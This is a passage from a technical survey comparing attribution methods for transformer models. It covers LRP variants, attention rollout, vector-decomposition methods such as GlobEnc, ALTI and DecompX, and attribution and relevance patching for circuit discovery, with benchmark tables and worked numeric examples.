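| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out itself | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

On short reviews, CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out far better than AttnLRP. In the example with A and B, by contrast, only AttnLRP detected B's negative effect. Either such cases are rare in this model, or the errors of the softmax rule outweigh the benefit of detecting them. On long reviews, the two methods agree with leave-one-out about equally well.

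The last row of the table is a reason not to treat leave-one-out scores as ground truth. Ranking IMDB tokens by these scores gives an area of 3.14, less than half the area for either LRP method. Long reviews contain many words with the same sentiment, so removing one has little effect while the others remain. The IMDB removal curves also use blocks of 16 tokens, whereas the leave-one-out scores are for single tokens. A method that agrees better with leave-one-out may therefore be worse at finding words that matter as a group.

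You et al. also froze the attention weights in only some layers. On SST, freezing them in the last six of BERT's 12 layers gave a correlation of 0.55, slightly better than freezing all 12. Freezing the first six gave only 0.29. They conclude that the softmax rule does the most damage in the middle and late layers.

The results for IMDB support only part of that conclusion. Freezing the first seven, eight or nine layers raised the correlation from 0.25 to 0.30, but freezing only the last two lowered it to 0.20. A rule for when to freeze may fail on one dataset if it was chosen on the other.

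You and colleagues divided each set of scores by its total, which reverses every sign when the total is negative. AttnLRP can produce negative totals for positive outputs, as it did for A and B, so this step could also have lowered its average correlation. The experiments cover only one type of model.

You et al. propose treating a larger part of the attention block as one operation when passing relevance back. This could remove the dependence on the order of multiplication and reduce the softmax error, but they have not built such a rule.

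### Finding the subject of a verb

Arras and colleagues use the test described earlier, which checks whether the scores identify the subject of a verb, without removing words. They used only sentences in which the model chose correctly. The method they call LRP freezes the attention weights, as CP-LRP does, and has a rule for each of the other layers. The table shows how often the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens.

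| Model | LRP with frozen attention weights | AttnLRP | Size of the gradient | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| BERT large | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

On Llama and BERT, AttnLRP is clearly better than freezing the weights, but on GPT-2 it is slightly worse. The share of positive relevance that falls on the subject follows the same pattern. On Llama 3.2 1B, it is 39% with AttnLRP and 22% with frozen weights. On GPT-2 small, it is 32% with AttnLRP and 37% with frozen weights.

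Arras and colleagues do not know why the model families differ. Llama's gated feed-forward layers contain a product that GPT-2 lacks, which might explain part of Llama's result, but AttnLRP also does better on BERT, which has no such product. BERT and GPT-2 differ in where they apply layer normalisation and in whether a token can attend to later words, and the experiment does not separate these factors.

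A fourth measure counts a token as correctly explained if the subject's score is positive and every other token's score is zero or negative. The LRP methods got between 0.23 and 0.45 on this measure, worse than the 0.50 for random scores. Arras and colleagues conclude that the measure rests on a false assumption, since words outside the subject can also support the correct verb form.

The test is easier to interpret than a removal curve because the inputs are ordinary sentences. But it does not directly test what AttnLRP adds. The subject's own content includes whether it is singular or plural, so a method that follows only the values could in principle identify the subject. A test of the query-key path would need words that affect the prediction only by redirecting attention.

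### Four operation types and a switch between the rules

Nishankar and colleagues include both attention rules in HiLRP and let the user switch between them. HiLRP sorts every step of a model into one of four types, each with its own rule.

| Type | Examples | Rule for relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map: the weights do not depend on the input | Query, key, value and output matrices; merging neighbouring patches | Proportional division, with extra weight on positive contributions |
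| Bilinear mixing: both factors depend on the input | Query times key; attention weight times value | Split equally, or freeze one factor |
| Normalisation and gating | Softmax, layer normalisation, sigmoid gates | Freeze the divisor or the gate |
| Reindexing: moves numbers without combining them | Splitting vectors into heads, cutting an image into windows | Copy the relevance |

If every step preserves the total score, so does a chain of them. We can therefore handle a new architecture built from these steps by labelling each module, without a new derivation. Models that mix tokens with a recurrence instead of attention would need a fifth rule.

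For bilinear mixing, both options preserve the total at the product. They differ afterwards because the equal split sends relevance into the softmax. In the HiLRP ablation, the version with AttnLRP's softmax expansion kept 0.29 of the relevance, while CP-LRP kept 0.82. On ViT-B, however, the softmax expansion located objects better. Nishankar and colleagues accept CP-LRP's weaker localisation there because they want scores that divide up the logit.

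Achtibat and colleagues intend the softmax constant to hold relevance, as a bias does, so a low retention figure is consistent with applying their rule correctly. But it does mean that the scores of the image patches account for much less of the logit. This is a disadvantage for a user who wants to say that a region contributed 20% of the prediction, though it may not matter to one who needs only a ranking.

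The gain in localisation is not consistent either. In a benchmark of 100 images, the highest-scoring pixel on ViT-B lay on the object in 78% of cases for AttnLRP and 70% for HiLRP. On DeiT-B, which has the same design but different training, the figures were 84% for AttnLRP and 90% for HiLRP.

Nishankar and colleagues do not use masking tests to settle the question, because hiding an important region barely changes the logit in these models. They are also cautious about localisation, because the objects in their images are large and central. A fixed bright spot in the middle, drawn without using the image, had the highest average precision of all.

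They prefer to compare explanations with Shapley values for image segments. On 50 images, with Shapley values estimated from 64 sampled orders of adding the segments to each image, the rank correlation with HiLRP was 0.53 for Swin-T and PVT-v2 and 0.42 for EfficientViT-B2. This comparison included Grad-CAM and three gradient methods but not AttnLRP, so it does not help to choose between the attention rules. Estimating Shapley values also requires hiding segments, so the estimates are subject to some of the same noise as masking tests.

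### Relevance for positions

A token's position can also affect a prediction, and in many language models it does so only through queries and keys. Attention by itself does not account for word order, so BERT and GPT-2 add a position vector to each word's embedding, while Llama rotates each query and key by angles that depend on the token's position. These rotations make the match scores depend on the distance between two tokens but leave the values unchanged.

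In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) observe that earlier LRP methods for transformers assigned no relevance to positions of either kind. They extend AttnLRP with rules that do.

When a model adds position vectors to word vectors, the proportional rule is enough. If one component of the combined vector is 0.4, with 0.3 from the word and 0.1 from the position, then one unit of relevance splits into 0.75 for the word and 0.25 for the position. Bakish and colleagues prove that leaving out the position's share violates conservation.

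Rotations encode position as a matrix that multiplies the query or key. AttnLRP first assigns relevance to the rotated query and key, and the new rule then gives half of the relevance of each to the rotation matrix. Each attention layer keeps its own positional score so that one layer's positional information does not overwrite another's. CP-LRP cannot assign relevance to position this way because it assigns none to the queries and keys.

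When a model copies the first word of a text, the word's identity explains what the model wrote, and its position explains why the model chose that word over the others. Bakish and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that existing rules poorly explain tasks that depend on position.

They report that their method outperforms AttnLRP on text and images, including with LLaMA 3, and that positional scores alone sometimes beat existing methods. In their image examples, the positional scores cover more of the object and look less fragmented. These results are some of the best evidence that the query-key path carries information that a value-only method misses.

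Their way of combining the scores is less convincing. For each token, they add the positive parts of its content score and its positional scores from all layers, and discard the negative parts. The results no longer sum to the output, and a high score may reflect the word, its position or both. Reporting content and position separately would keep the information the method was designed to recover.

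### Why the tests disagree

On the evidence so far, AttnLRP is the better choice for ranking tokens in Llama models, where it performed best in every comparison reported here. Frozen weights were slightly better at finding the subject in GPT-2. In BERT, AttnLRP was better at finding the subject, but CP-LRP agreed more closely with leave-one-out on short reviews. In vision transformers, the attention rule often matters less than the rules for the linear layers.

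Even on one model, different tests can favour different methods. *Playing the Network Backward* compared its own value-path method with AttnLRP on ViT-B/16, using 565 test images with exact outlines of the objects. The value-path method put 71% of its positive attribution inside the outlines, and AttnLRP put 64%. AttnLRP was better at finding the pixels that mattered to the model. When the researchers hid the highest-scoring pixels first, the area under the output curve was 6.43 for AttnLRP and 7.48 for the value-path method (lower is better).

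The likely reason is that an outline marks only the object, while the model may also use the background. The value-path method's settings concentrate scores on a few strong routes. This helps if the object contains those routes but hurts if the model relies on evidence elsewhere. With settings chosen for pixel removal instead, the method's area improved to 6.78, still behind AttnLRP.

This also explains why the result seems to contradict the HiLRP ablation, in which the softmax expansion localised better on ViT-B. The ablation changed only the attention rule, whereas *Playing the Network Backward* compared two complete methods that differ in several rules and settings, so its result is weaker evidence on whether queries and keys should receive scores. The most informative tests in this section are those that switch only the attention rule. The γ-rule comparison by Achtibat and colleagues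 shows a small gain for AttnLRP on one vision transformer, the layer-by-layer experiment on BERT shows mixed results, and the HiLRP ablation shows a trade-off between localisation and conservation.

*DAVE* (2026), a more recent method for vision transformers, treats the whole network as an input-dependent matrix that multiplies the input. The gradient is then the matrix plus a term for how the matrix changes with the input, which includes changes in the attention weights. *DAVE* drops this second term, as CP-LRP does at each attention layer. It then averages the result over slightly transformed copies of the image and smooths the final map.

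The model computes new attention weights for every copy, so the average partly reflects how attention responds to the input. Averaging still does not assign scores to queries and keys. It is mainly meant to remove grid patterns caused by cutting the image into patches.

Averaging of this kind is slow. *Playing the Network Backward* added it to its value-path method with 50 copies per image, which increased the time per image from 0.17 to 8.66 seconds. The scores became less sensitive to small changes in the image, and more of the highest-scoring pixels lay on the object. However, the share of attribution inside the object's outline fell slightly, from 71% to 70%.

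## Can contributions be tracked forwards, token by token?

All the methods so far start from the output and pass scores back. The alternative is to start from the inputs. At each layer, write every token's vector as a sum of contributions from the input tokens,

$$x_t^{(\ell)}=\sum_k x_{t\leftarrow k}^{(\ell)},$$

and carry this sum up through the network. At the top, the sum for the vector that the classifier reads explains the prediction. In BERT, that vector belongs to [CLS], a special token placed before the text. The first methods reduced each contribution to a single number at every layer, and most later progress came from keeping more of the vector.

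### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout, which uses only the attention weights. It averages the weights over the heads to get one matrix $A_\ell$ per layer, mixes this matrix with the identity to stand for the residual connection, and multiplies across layers:

$$\hat A_\ell=\tfrac12 I+\tfrac12 A_\ell,\qquad R=\hat A_L\cdots\hat A_2\hat A_1.$$

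Row $t$ of $R$ holds the shares of the input tokens in token $t$. Consider two tokens and two layers with

$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.4\\0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix},\quad A_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.8\\0.4&0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

Mixing in the identity and multiplying gives

$$R=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.4\\0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.52&0.48\\0.24&0.76\end{pmatrix}.$$

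If the classifier reads the first token, the scores are 0.52 and 0.48. The 0.48 is a sum over two paths: $0.6\cdot0.2=0.12$ through the first token's middle vector and $0.4\cdot0.9=0.36$ through the second's.

The half comes from writing a layer as $V+AV=(I+A)V$ and dividing by 2 so that the rows sum to 1. That would be reasonable if attention's output vectors were about as large as those on the residual connection, but they don't have to be. In the example, an identity share of 80% lowers the second token's score to 0.22 and a share of 20% raises it to 0.65, so this arbitrary constant determines which token ranks first. Rollout also can't give a token a negative score, and its scores are the same whichever class we want to explain.

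Abnar and Zuidema first tested rollout on a six-layer model trained to predict whether the next verb is singular or plural. They replaced one word at a time with an "unknown" token and measured the resulting drop in probability. The rank correlation between this drop and the final-layer scores was 0.71 for rollout and 0.29 for raw attention weights. Attention flow, a variant that treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow, reached 0.70 but takes far longer on long inputs. On DistilBERT, fine-tuned for film reviews, rollout's correlation with input gradients was only 0.13, against 0.09 for raw attention. Abnar and Zuidema advise caution because the method makes many simplifying assumptions.

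In deep models, rollout also gives every output token nearly the same scores over the input tokens. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, measured this in tabular transformers that predict a person's age from 72 metabolic and clinical variables. They computed half the sum of absolute differences between each pair of rows of $R$ and took the largest value, so 0 means that all rows are identical. This value is 0.28 in the example above. In their models it was 0.17 with three layers, 0.00076 with 11 and 0.0000015 with 20, while accuracy hardly changed.

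Most of this convergence comes from the formula itself. If every token attended equally to all tokens, each layer would halve the difference between rows, and 20 layers would leave $0.5^{20}\approx0.00000095$, close to the measured value. The shared row carries some information about the model, since it was further from uniform in trained than in untrained models, but it is a poor guide to the prediction. On average, 50% to 78% of the six variables that rollout ranked highest were also in the top six of a gradient-based approximation to Shapley values, but the correlation over all 72 variables was close to zero. Biccari and colleagues use rollout to diagnose how attention spreads and state explicitly that they do not use it as a faithful attribution.

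### How much does a layer mix?

*Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the fixed half with a measured value. An attention weight is a poor measure of contribution on its own, because the contribution also depends on the length of the vector it multiplies. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 2 contributes one of length 0.2.

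Let $f^h(x_s)$ be token $s$ after the value and output matrices of head $h$, and let $y_t$ be the sum of the residual and the attention output. In BERT, layer normalisation follows this sum, and the result splits exactly into

$$\mathrm{LN}(y_t)=\sum_s g\Big(\sum_h a^h_{ts}f^h(x_s)\Big)+g(x_t)+\beta,\qquad g(v)=\gamma\odot\frac{v-\mathrm{mean}(v)}{\sigma(y_t)}.$$

Layer normalisation divides every piece by the same number, the standard deviation of the full sum, so the pieces add up. The backward methods freeze this same divisor. The residual term $g(x_t)$ belongs to token $t$, so it goes on the diagonal of the contribution matrix. The shift $\beta$ does not come from any token, and Kobayashi and colleagues leave it out.

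They then compared the length of everything that arrives from other tokens with the length of what token $t$ keeps of itself. The table gives the share from other tokens, averaged over all layers and 992 Wikipedia passages.

| How the share is computed | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Vector lengths, attention only | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights with rollout's fixed half | 48.6% | 47.9% |
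| Vector lengths with the residual connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Vector lengths with residual and normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

Rollout therefore overstates the mixing in a typical BERT layer by a factor of about 2.5. This is partly because the value and output matrices tend to shrink vectors in the larger models, and partly because heads often put large weights on tokens whose transformed vectors are small. Using a different constant in rollout would not fix the problem, because the share of mixing varied between 1.3% and 61.3% within BERT-base, and averaged 37% in BERT-tiny but 15% in BERT-large.

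Tokens can become heavily mixed over many layers even if each layer mixes them only a little. Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023) argue in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* that counting the whole residual vector as "preserved" is misleading, because earlier layers have already mixed it. If we treat the lengths as shares, and each of twelve layers takes in 18.8% from other tokens, only about 8% of the original token remains.

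### What a length leaves out

Kobayashi and colleagues analysed single layers, and *GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) extended the analysis to the whole model. GlobEnc also includes each block's second residual connection and second normalisation, but skips the feed-forward layer's own output because it is nonlinear. It then multiplies the resulting matrices of vector lengths across layers, as rollout does. It doesn't need rollout's fixed weight of one half for the residual connection, because the diagonal of each matrix already includes the residual.

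As a yardstick, they used the length of each token's gradient × input vector. Taking the length avoids the zero sum at layer normalisation, but it discards the sign. On BERT fine-tuned for film reviews, the rank correlations were:

| Scores multiplied across layers | Correlation with gradient × input |
|---|---|
| Attention weights, fixed half | −0.24 |
| Attention weights, measured residual share | 0.19 |
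| Vector lengths with residual | 0.73 |
| Vector lengths with residual and first normalisation | −0.21 |
| Vector lengths with residual and both normalisations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 |

The first two rows isolate the effect of the arbitrary half, which is large. The fourth row is more surprising, because it does terribly despite using the exact decomposition of the attention block. Modarressi and colleagues found that both normalisations have a few extreme scale weights, and that these work in opposite directions. Including only the first normalisation lets a few coordinates dominate the length of every vector. I expect similar trouble whenever a method summarises a vector too early, and three small vectors are enough to show it.

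Suppose the vector that the classifier reads is $y=(1,1)$, and that tokens A, B and C contributed $(5,0)$, $(-4,0)$ and $(0,1)$.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, as a share | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| ALTI (explained below) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Score for a class that reads the first coordinate | 5 | −4 | 0 |
| Score for a class that reads the second coordinate | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A and B oppose each other and nearly cancel, and neither affects the second class, but their lengths make them look like the two main supporters of whatever the model predicts. The same problem occurs between layers. If the next layer uses only the second coordinate, it passes on only C's contribution, but a matrix of lengths still assigns 90% of the credit to A and B.

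Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, tried to recover the direction with a method called ALTI. It asks how close each contribution $T_s$ lies to the block's output $y$:

$$c_s=\max\big(0,\ \lVert y\rVert_1-\lVert y-T_s\rVert_1\big),$$

rescaled to sum to 1. The subscript 1 means the sum of absolute coordinates, which is less sensitive to a few extreme coordinates than the ordinary length. In the example $\lVert y\rVert_1=2$, and the distances are 5, 6 and 1, so C gets everything. ALTI no longer mistakes a large vector for a helpful one, but it also drops A, whose removal would change the first coordinate from 1 to −4.

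For BERT on short film reviews, ALTI had a comprehensiveness of 0.317, compared with 0.223 for integrated gradients, 0.174 for GlobEnc and 0.074 for rollout. Most of the gain came from using distances. Switching from vector lengths to Euclidean distances alone raised comprehensiveness from 0.134 to 0.300, and measuring distance by the sum of absolute coordinate differences instead added only 0.017. Ferrando and colleagues note that ALTI can't explain why the model predicts one class rather than another, because it stops below the classifier.

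### Carrying the whole vector

*DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) keeps the full vector $x_{t\leftarrow k}$ for every pair of tokens, instead of summarising it between layers, and passes it through each operation. It holds the attention weights and the normalisation divisor fixed at their computed values. For the activation function in the feed-forward layer, it multiplies every contribution by the same slope, the function's output divided by its input. If a ReLU receives $3-1=2$, the slope is 1 and the contributions remain 3 and −1. If it receives $2-3=-1$, the slope is 0 and both contributions become 0, although removing the −3 would have raised the output to 2.

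DecompX also tracks each token's contribution through the classifier, so each token gets a signed score for each class. It divides every bias among the tokens, which makes each class's scores sum to its logit and reduces the inflated scores of separator tokens.

With the attention weights, layer normalisation divisors and activation slopes fixed, the network is a chain of linear maps plus biases. Propagating a token's vector forward through this chain to the logit gives the same number as multiplying the vector by the gradient propagated back from the logit. Apart from its bias step, DecompX therefore gives the same scores as a backward pass that fixes the same three quantities, which is CP-LRP with a rule for the activation function. Like CP-LRP, it doesn't credit tokens for their effect on the attention weights.

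For 500 tokens and vectors of 768 numbers, DecompX has to store 192 million numbers for one layer's output, whereas a backward pass stores one gradient per token. But with DecompX, a single forward pass produces attributions for all classes and every intermediate token.

Modarressi and colleagues tested DecompX by masking the highest-scoring tokens and averaging the drop in the predicted class's probability over several masking ratios. A larger drop is better.

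| Method | Film reviews (SST-2) | Entailment (MNLI) | Questions (QNLI) | Hate speech (HateXplain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Gradient × input | 0.310 | 0.544 | 0.366 | 0.433 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |

ALTI's lead over integrated gradients disappears on the two tasks that compare a pair of texts. DecompX leads by a wide margin on every task, but it is also the only method in the table with signed scores. The gradient methods' scores were reduced to vector lengths, which can't be negative, so these methods may mask words that lower the predicted class's probability, and masking those words raises it. Some of DecompX's lead must come from this difference. The ablations support this, since removing the classifier, and with it the signs,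 hurt DecompX more than removing the feed-forward layers or the biases.

Keeping whole vectors helps on its own, since DecompX still did better than GlobEnc without the classifier, feed-forward layers and biases. The experiments cover BERT and RoBERTa on English classification tasks and don't include a comparison with CP-LRP, the closest backward method.

### Attention maps weighted by gradients

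Chefer and colleagues, whose rescaling of residual scores came up earlier, combine a backward pass with rollout. They propagate relevance $R_{A_\ell}$ and gradients $\nabla A_\ell$ from the chosen class to each attention map, multiply the two entry by entry, set negative products to zero and average over heads. The result replaces the raw attention weights:

$$M_\ell=I+\mathrm{mean}_h\big(\nabla A_\ell\odot R_{A_\ell}\big)^+,\qquad C=M_L\cdots M_1.$$

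The [CLS] row of $C$, without the special tokens, gives the scores of the image patches or words. The gradients make the map depend on the class, unlike rollout's map. But the scores don't sum to the logit, and they can't show evidence against a class. The product also has a hidden sign error, because a link whose gradient and relevance are both negative comes out positive.

On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, Chefer and colleagues masked each image's most relevant pixels first and measured the area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better. Their method scored 17.0, rollout 20.1 and raw attention 24.0. On 4,276 images with outlined objects, the overlap between the map and the object was 62.0% for their method and 55.4% for rollout. The map from the last block alone scored 18.0 on the masking test and 59.9% on overlap, so the gain over rollout comes mostly from the weighting and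 little from accumulating over layers.

In the nine-dataset comparison by Ali and colleagues, another method that weights attention maps by gradients did better than rollout but worse than CP-LRP.

### Value zeroing and later comparisons

Mohebbi and colleagues measure contributions by intervention, using a method called value zeroing. To find how much token $t$ draws from token $s$ in a layer, they set the value vector of $s$ to zero in every head, keep the attention weights fixed, and recompute the layer's output for $t$. The score is the cosine distance between the new output and the original. The recomputation includes the feed-forward layer and both normalisations without approximation. Because the attention weights stay fixed, the score measures only the value path, and because it is a distance, it doesn't show whether a contribution is positive or negative.

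They tested it on sentences where one cue word determines the correct form of a masked word, as "pictures" does in "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne". They blanked out each token in turn and correlated the drop in the correct word's probability with scores multiplied across layers.

| Scores | BERT, pre-trained | BERT, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.10 | −0.07 |
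| Vector lengths, attention only | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Vector lengths with residual and first normalisation | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| GlobEnc | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| ALTI | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Value zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |

GlobEnc agreed closely with gradients on film reviews but does not agree with blanking-out here at all, a difference that reflects the yardsticks as much as GlobEnc. Value zeroing ranks first, but its correlation of 0.31 is weak. In the *DecompX* paper, Modarressi and colleagues attribute this to the final step, where value zeroing uses rollout to combine its layers and so loses the same information as the methods it beats.

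Another of Mohebbi and colleagues' tests is less convincing. They correlated, across layers, the weight on the cue word with how well a separate classifier could read singular or plural from the masked word's vector. The correlation was 0.65 for value zeroing and −0.96 for gradient × input. But the classifier improves steadily with depth, so any score that falls with depth gets a strongly negative correlation, whatever its merits.

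Value zeroing also did well in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues, 2026), which extracted attribution maps from two translation models and fed them into the attention layers of a smaller student model. The test assumes that a better explanation should help the student more. Across three language pairs, raw attention, value zeroing and a layer-level version of gradient × input improved translations most. Integrated gradients and ordinary gradient × input gave smaller and less consistent improvements.

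The design favours attention-like maps, because the student receives them through its own attention. Nourbakhsh and colleagues found that the maps that helped most were also the easiest for another transformer to learn to reproduce. Some maps were computed from the reference translation, so they also leak information about the answer. A map can therefore be useful to the student without showing what the original model relied on. Neither this study nor that of Biccari and colleagues tested DecompX or any form of LRP, so the 2026 results don't show whether tracking contributions forwards is better than passing them back.

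## How are the same rules used to trace components inside language models?

A backward pass can stop at an attention head, a neuron or a learned feature before it reaches the input tokens. If a component adds the vector $c$ to the residual stream, and $\tilde g$ is the gradient that arrives there under the chosen propagation rules, the component's score is $c\cdot\tilde g$. Researchers use these scores to find circuits, small sets of components that together produce a behaviour. The rules chosen for normalisation and attention affect component scores as much as they affect token scores. But component scores are easier to check, because a researcher can replace a component's output while the model runs and measure the effect.

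### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution traces a logit back only through the final normalisation. It takes the dot product of each component's addition to the residual stream with the output matrix's row for one word, then divides by the normalisation's frozen divisor $\sigma$. If three components contribute 6, −2 and 1 before the division and $\sigma=2$, their scores are 3, −1 and 0.5, and the logit is 2.5 plus any bias.

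These scores have the frozen-divisor error that Baroni and colleagues measured. They also cover only direct effects, which, as Jantsch and colleagues point out, makes them hard to interpret for early layers. An early head that affects the model's output only through a later head can get a score of zero.

### Attribution patching

Activation patching measures both the direct and indirect effects of an activation on the model's output $f$. It runs the model on two prompts that differ in one detail, replaces the activation's value $c$ in the first run with its value $c'$ from the second, and records the change in $f$. A standard test is indirect object identification (IOI). In the first prompt, John and Mary go to a store and John gives a bag to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". In the second, Mary gives the bag, so the next word should be "John". Here $f$ is the difference between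 the two names' logits.

Each replacement needs its own forward pass. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Attribution patching, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced as a fast approximation, estimates all the effects together:

$$\hat\Delta=(c'-c)\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial c}.$$

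Attribution patching needs two forward passes and one backward pass. Nanda estimates that it is about 30,000 times as fast as activation patching for every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. Apart from the sign, its formula is gradient × input with the second prompt's activation as the reference, so it has the same weaknesses as gradient × input.

In GPT-2 small, the estimates were good for single heads but poor for the whole residual stream and the first feed-forward layer. Nanda recommends using the method to generate hypotheses, then checking the top candidates with real patching. On this view, overlooking an important component is worse than flagging an unimportant one, because the check will catch only components that were wrongly flagged.

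### Where the gradient estimate fails

Normalisation causes errors when the replaced vector is a large part of the residual stream. Suppose the stream is $(3,4)$, the model divides it by its length of 5, and the output is the first coordinate, 0.6. Replacing the stream with $(-3,4)$ changes the output to −0.6, a drop of 1.2. The ordinary gradient predicts a drop of 0.77, while a frozen divisor predicts the correct drop because the two vectors have the same length. Replacing the stream with $(6,8)$ instead leaves the output unchanged. The gradient predicts this correctly, but the frozen divisor predicts a rise of 0.6. Freezing therefore suits patching between similar prompts, whose vectors probably have similar lengths, better than deletion.

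Gradient estimates can be even less accurate for a softmax, as in the earlier example of two tokens with values 1 and 0 and match scores 10 and 0. If a new key lowers the first score to −10, the output falls from almost 1 to almost 0, but the gradient estimates a drop of only 0.0009. Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the attention weights with the new key or query, then using the gradient only for the rest of the network. In Pythia-12B, this correction removed many of the cases where attribution patching had missed an important key or query.

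Errors also occur when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If the direct effect is 5 and the indirect effect is −4.5, the total is 0.5. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% reduces the estimated total to 0.05. GradDrop addresses this by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates, which requires one extra backward pass per layer.

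*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a different softmax problem, "attention self-repair". Suppose three tokens have values 1, 1 and 0 and attention weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Suppressing the match score of either of the first two tokens moves its attention to the other, so the output stays at 1. The output changes only if both scores are suppressed. The gradient for each match score is zero, and AttnLRP also gives each one an attribution of zero because it uses the same slopes.

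GIM computes the slope of the softmax at a higher temperature, which makes the attention weights more even. With match scores of 10, 10 and 0, a temperature of 10 raises the slope for the first score from about 0.00001 to 0.007. GIM also freezes the normalisation divisor and halves gradients at products. It achieved the best results on the circuit-finding part of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests how well a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. Patching one score at a time would also give zero in the three-token example. GIM is designed to estimate a joint effect, so its estimates can differ from single-patch results without being wrong.

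The halving rule assumes a reference of zero, which patching rarely uses. In an example from Edin and colleagues, an input $X=3$ sets both a query, $4X$, and a key, $5X$, so the match score is $20X^2=180$. Replacing $X$ with 0 lowers the score by 180, but the gradient estimate is 360, which halving corrects exactly. If the second prompt has $X=1$ instead, the score drops by 160, but the gradient estimate is 240 and halving it gives 120.

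A second-order correction works in both cases. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add half the curvature of the output along the replacement:

$$\hat\Delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta,\qquad \delta=c'-c,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the activation. For $X=1$, the correction is $\tfrac12\cdot 4\cdot 40=80$, which reduces the predicted drop from 240 to the correct 160. Computing it takes one additional backward pass. The size of the correction relative to the first estimate shows which scores are unreliable, so users can correct only those.

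Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from nonlinear operations further down the network, not from the replaced component's own activation function. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it ($r=0.04$). Correcting the estimates with local curvature alone made them worse. Their method reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B when it split the replacement into five steps.

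### Relevance patching

If the error builds up along the path to the output, changing the propagation rules along that path may reduce it. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient in attribution patching with LRP coefficients. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes this as taking the gradient of a replacement model with the same forward pass but a different backward pass. The method still requires two forward passes and one backward pass.

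In RelP, Jafari and colleagues freeze the normalisation divisor and treat each activation function as multiplication by a fixed slope. In Qwen2 and Gemma 2, they also halve gradients at the products in the gated feed-forward layers. They list freezing the attention weights as an available rule but don't use it, so gradients still pass through the softmax as usual. RelP as tested is therefore neither CP-LRP nor AttnLRP, and its results don't show how to treat attention.

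Each cell shows how well the two estimates correlate with activation patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts, first for attribution patching and then for RelP.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | Feed-forward outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.67 → 0.88 | 0.96 → 0.98 | 0.55 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
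| Pythia-70M | 0.73 → 0.90 | 0.98 → 0.99 | 0.51 → 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.90 | 0.50 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 → 0.92 | 0.93 → 0.97 | 0.72 → 0.98 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |

RelP does better in 23 of the 24 comparisons, often by a large margin. The worst results are for Qwen2-7B, the largest model, which is a concern because researchers most need estimates that take little compute when they study large models. Correlation also doesn't measure scale, so estimates that were all half the correct size would still have a correlation of 1.

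The experiment does not test each rule separately. In GPT-2, the gain must come from the frozen divisor, the activation rule or both. Attribution patching did not improve when Baroni and colleagues removed layer normalisation, so the activation rule may account for much of the gain. This is only weak evidence, because removing a layer is a different change from freezing its divisor on the backward pass.

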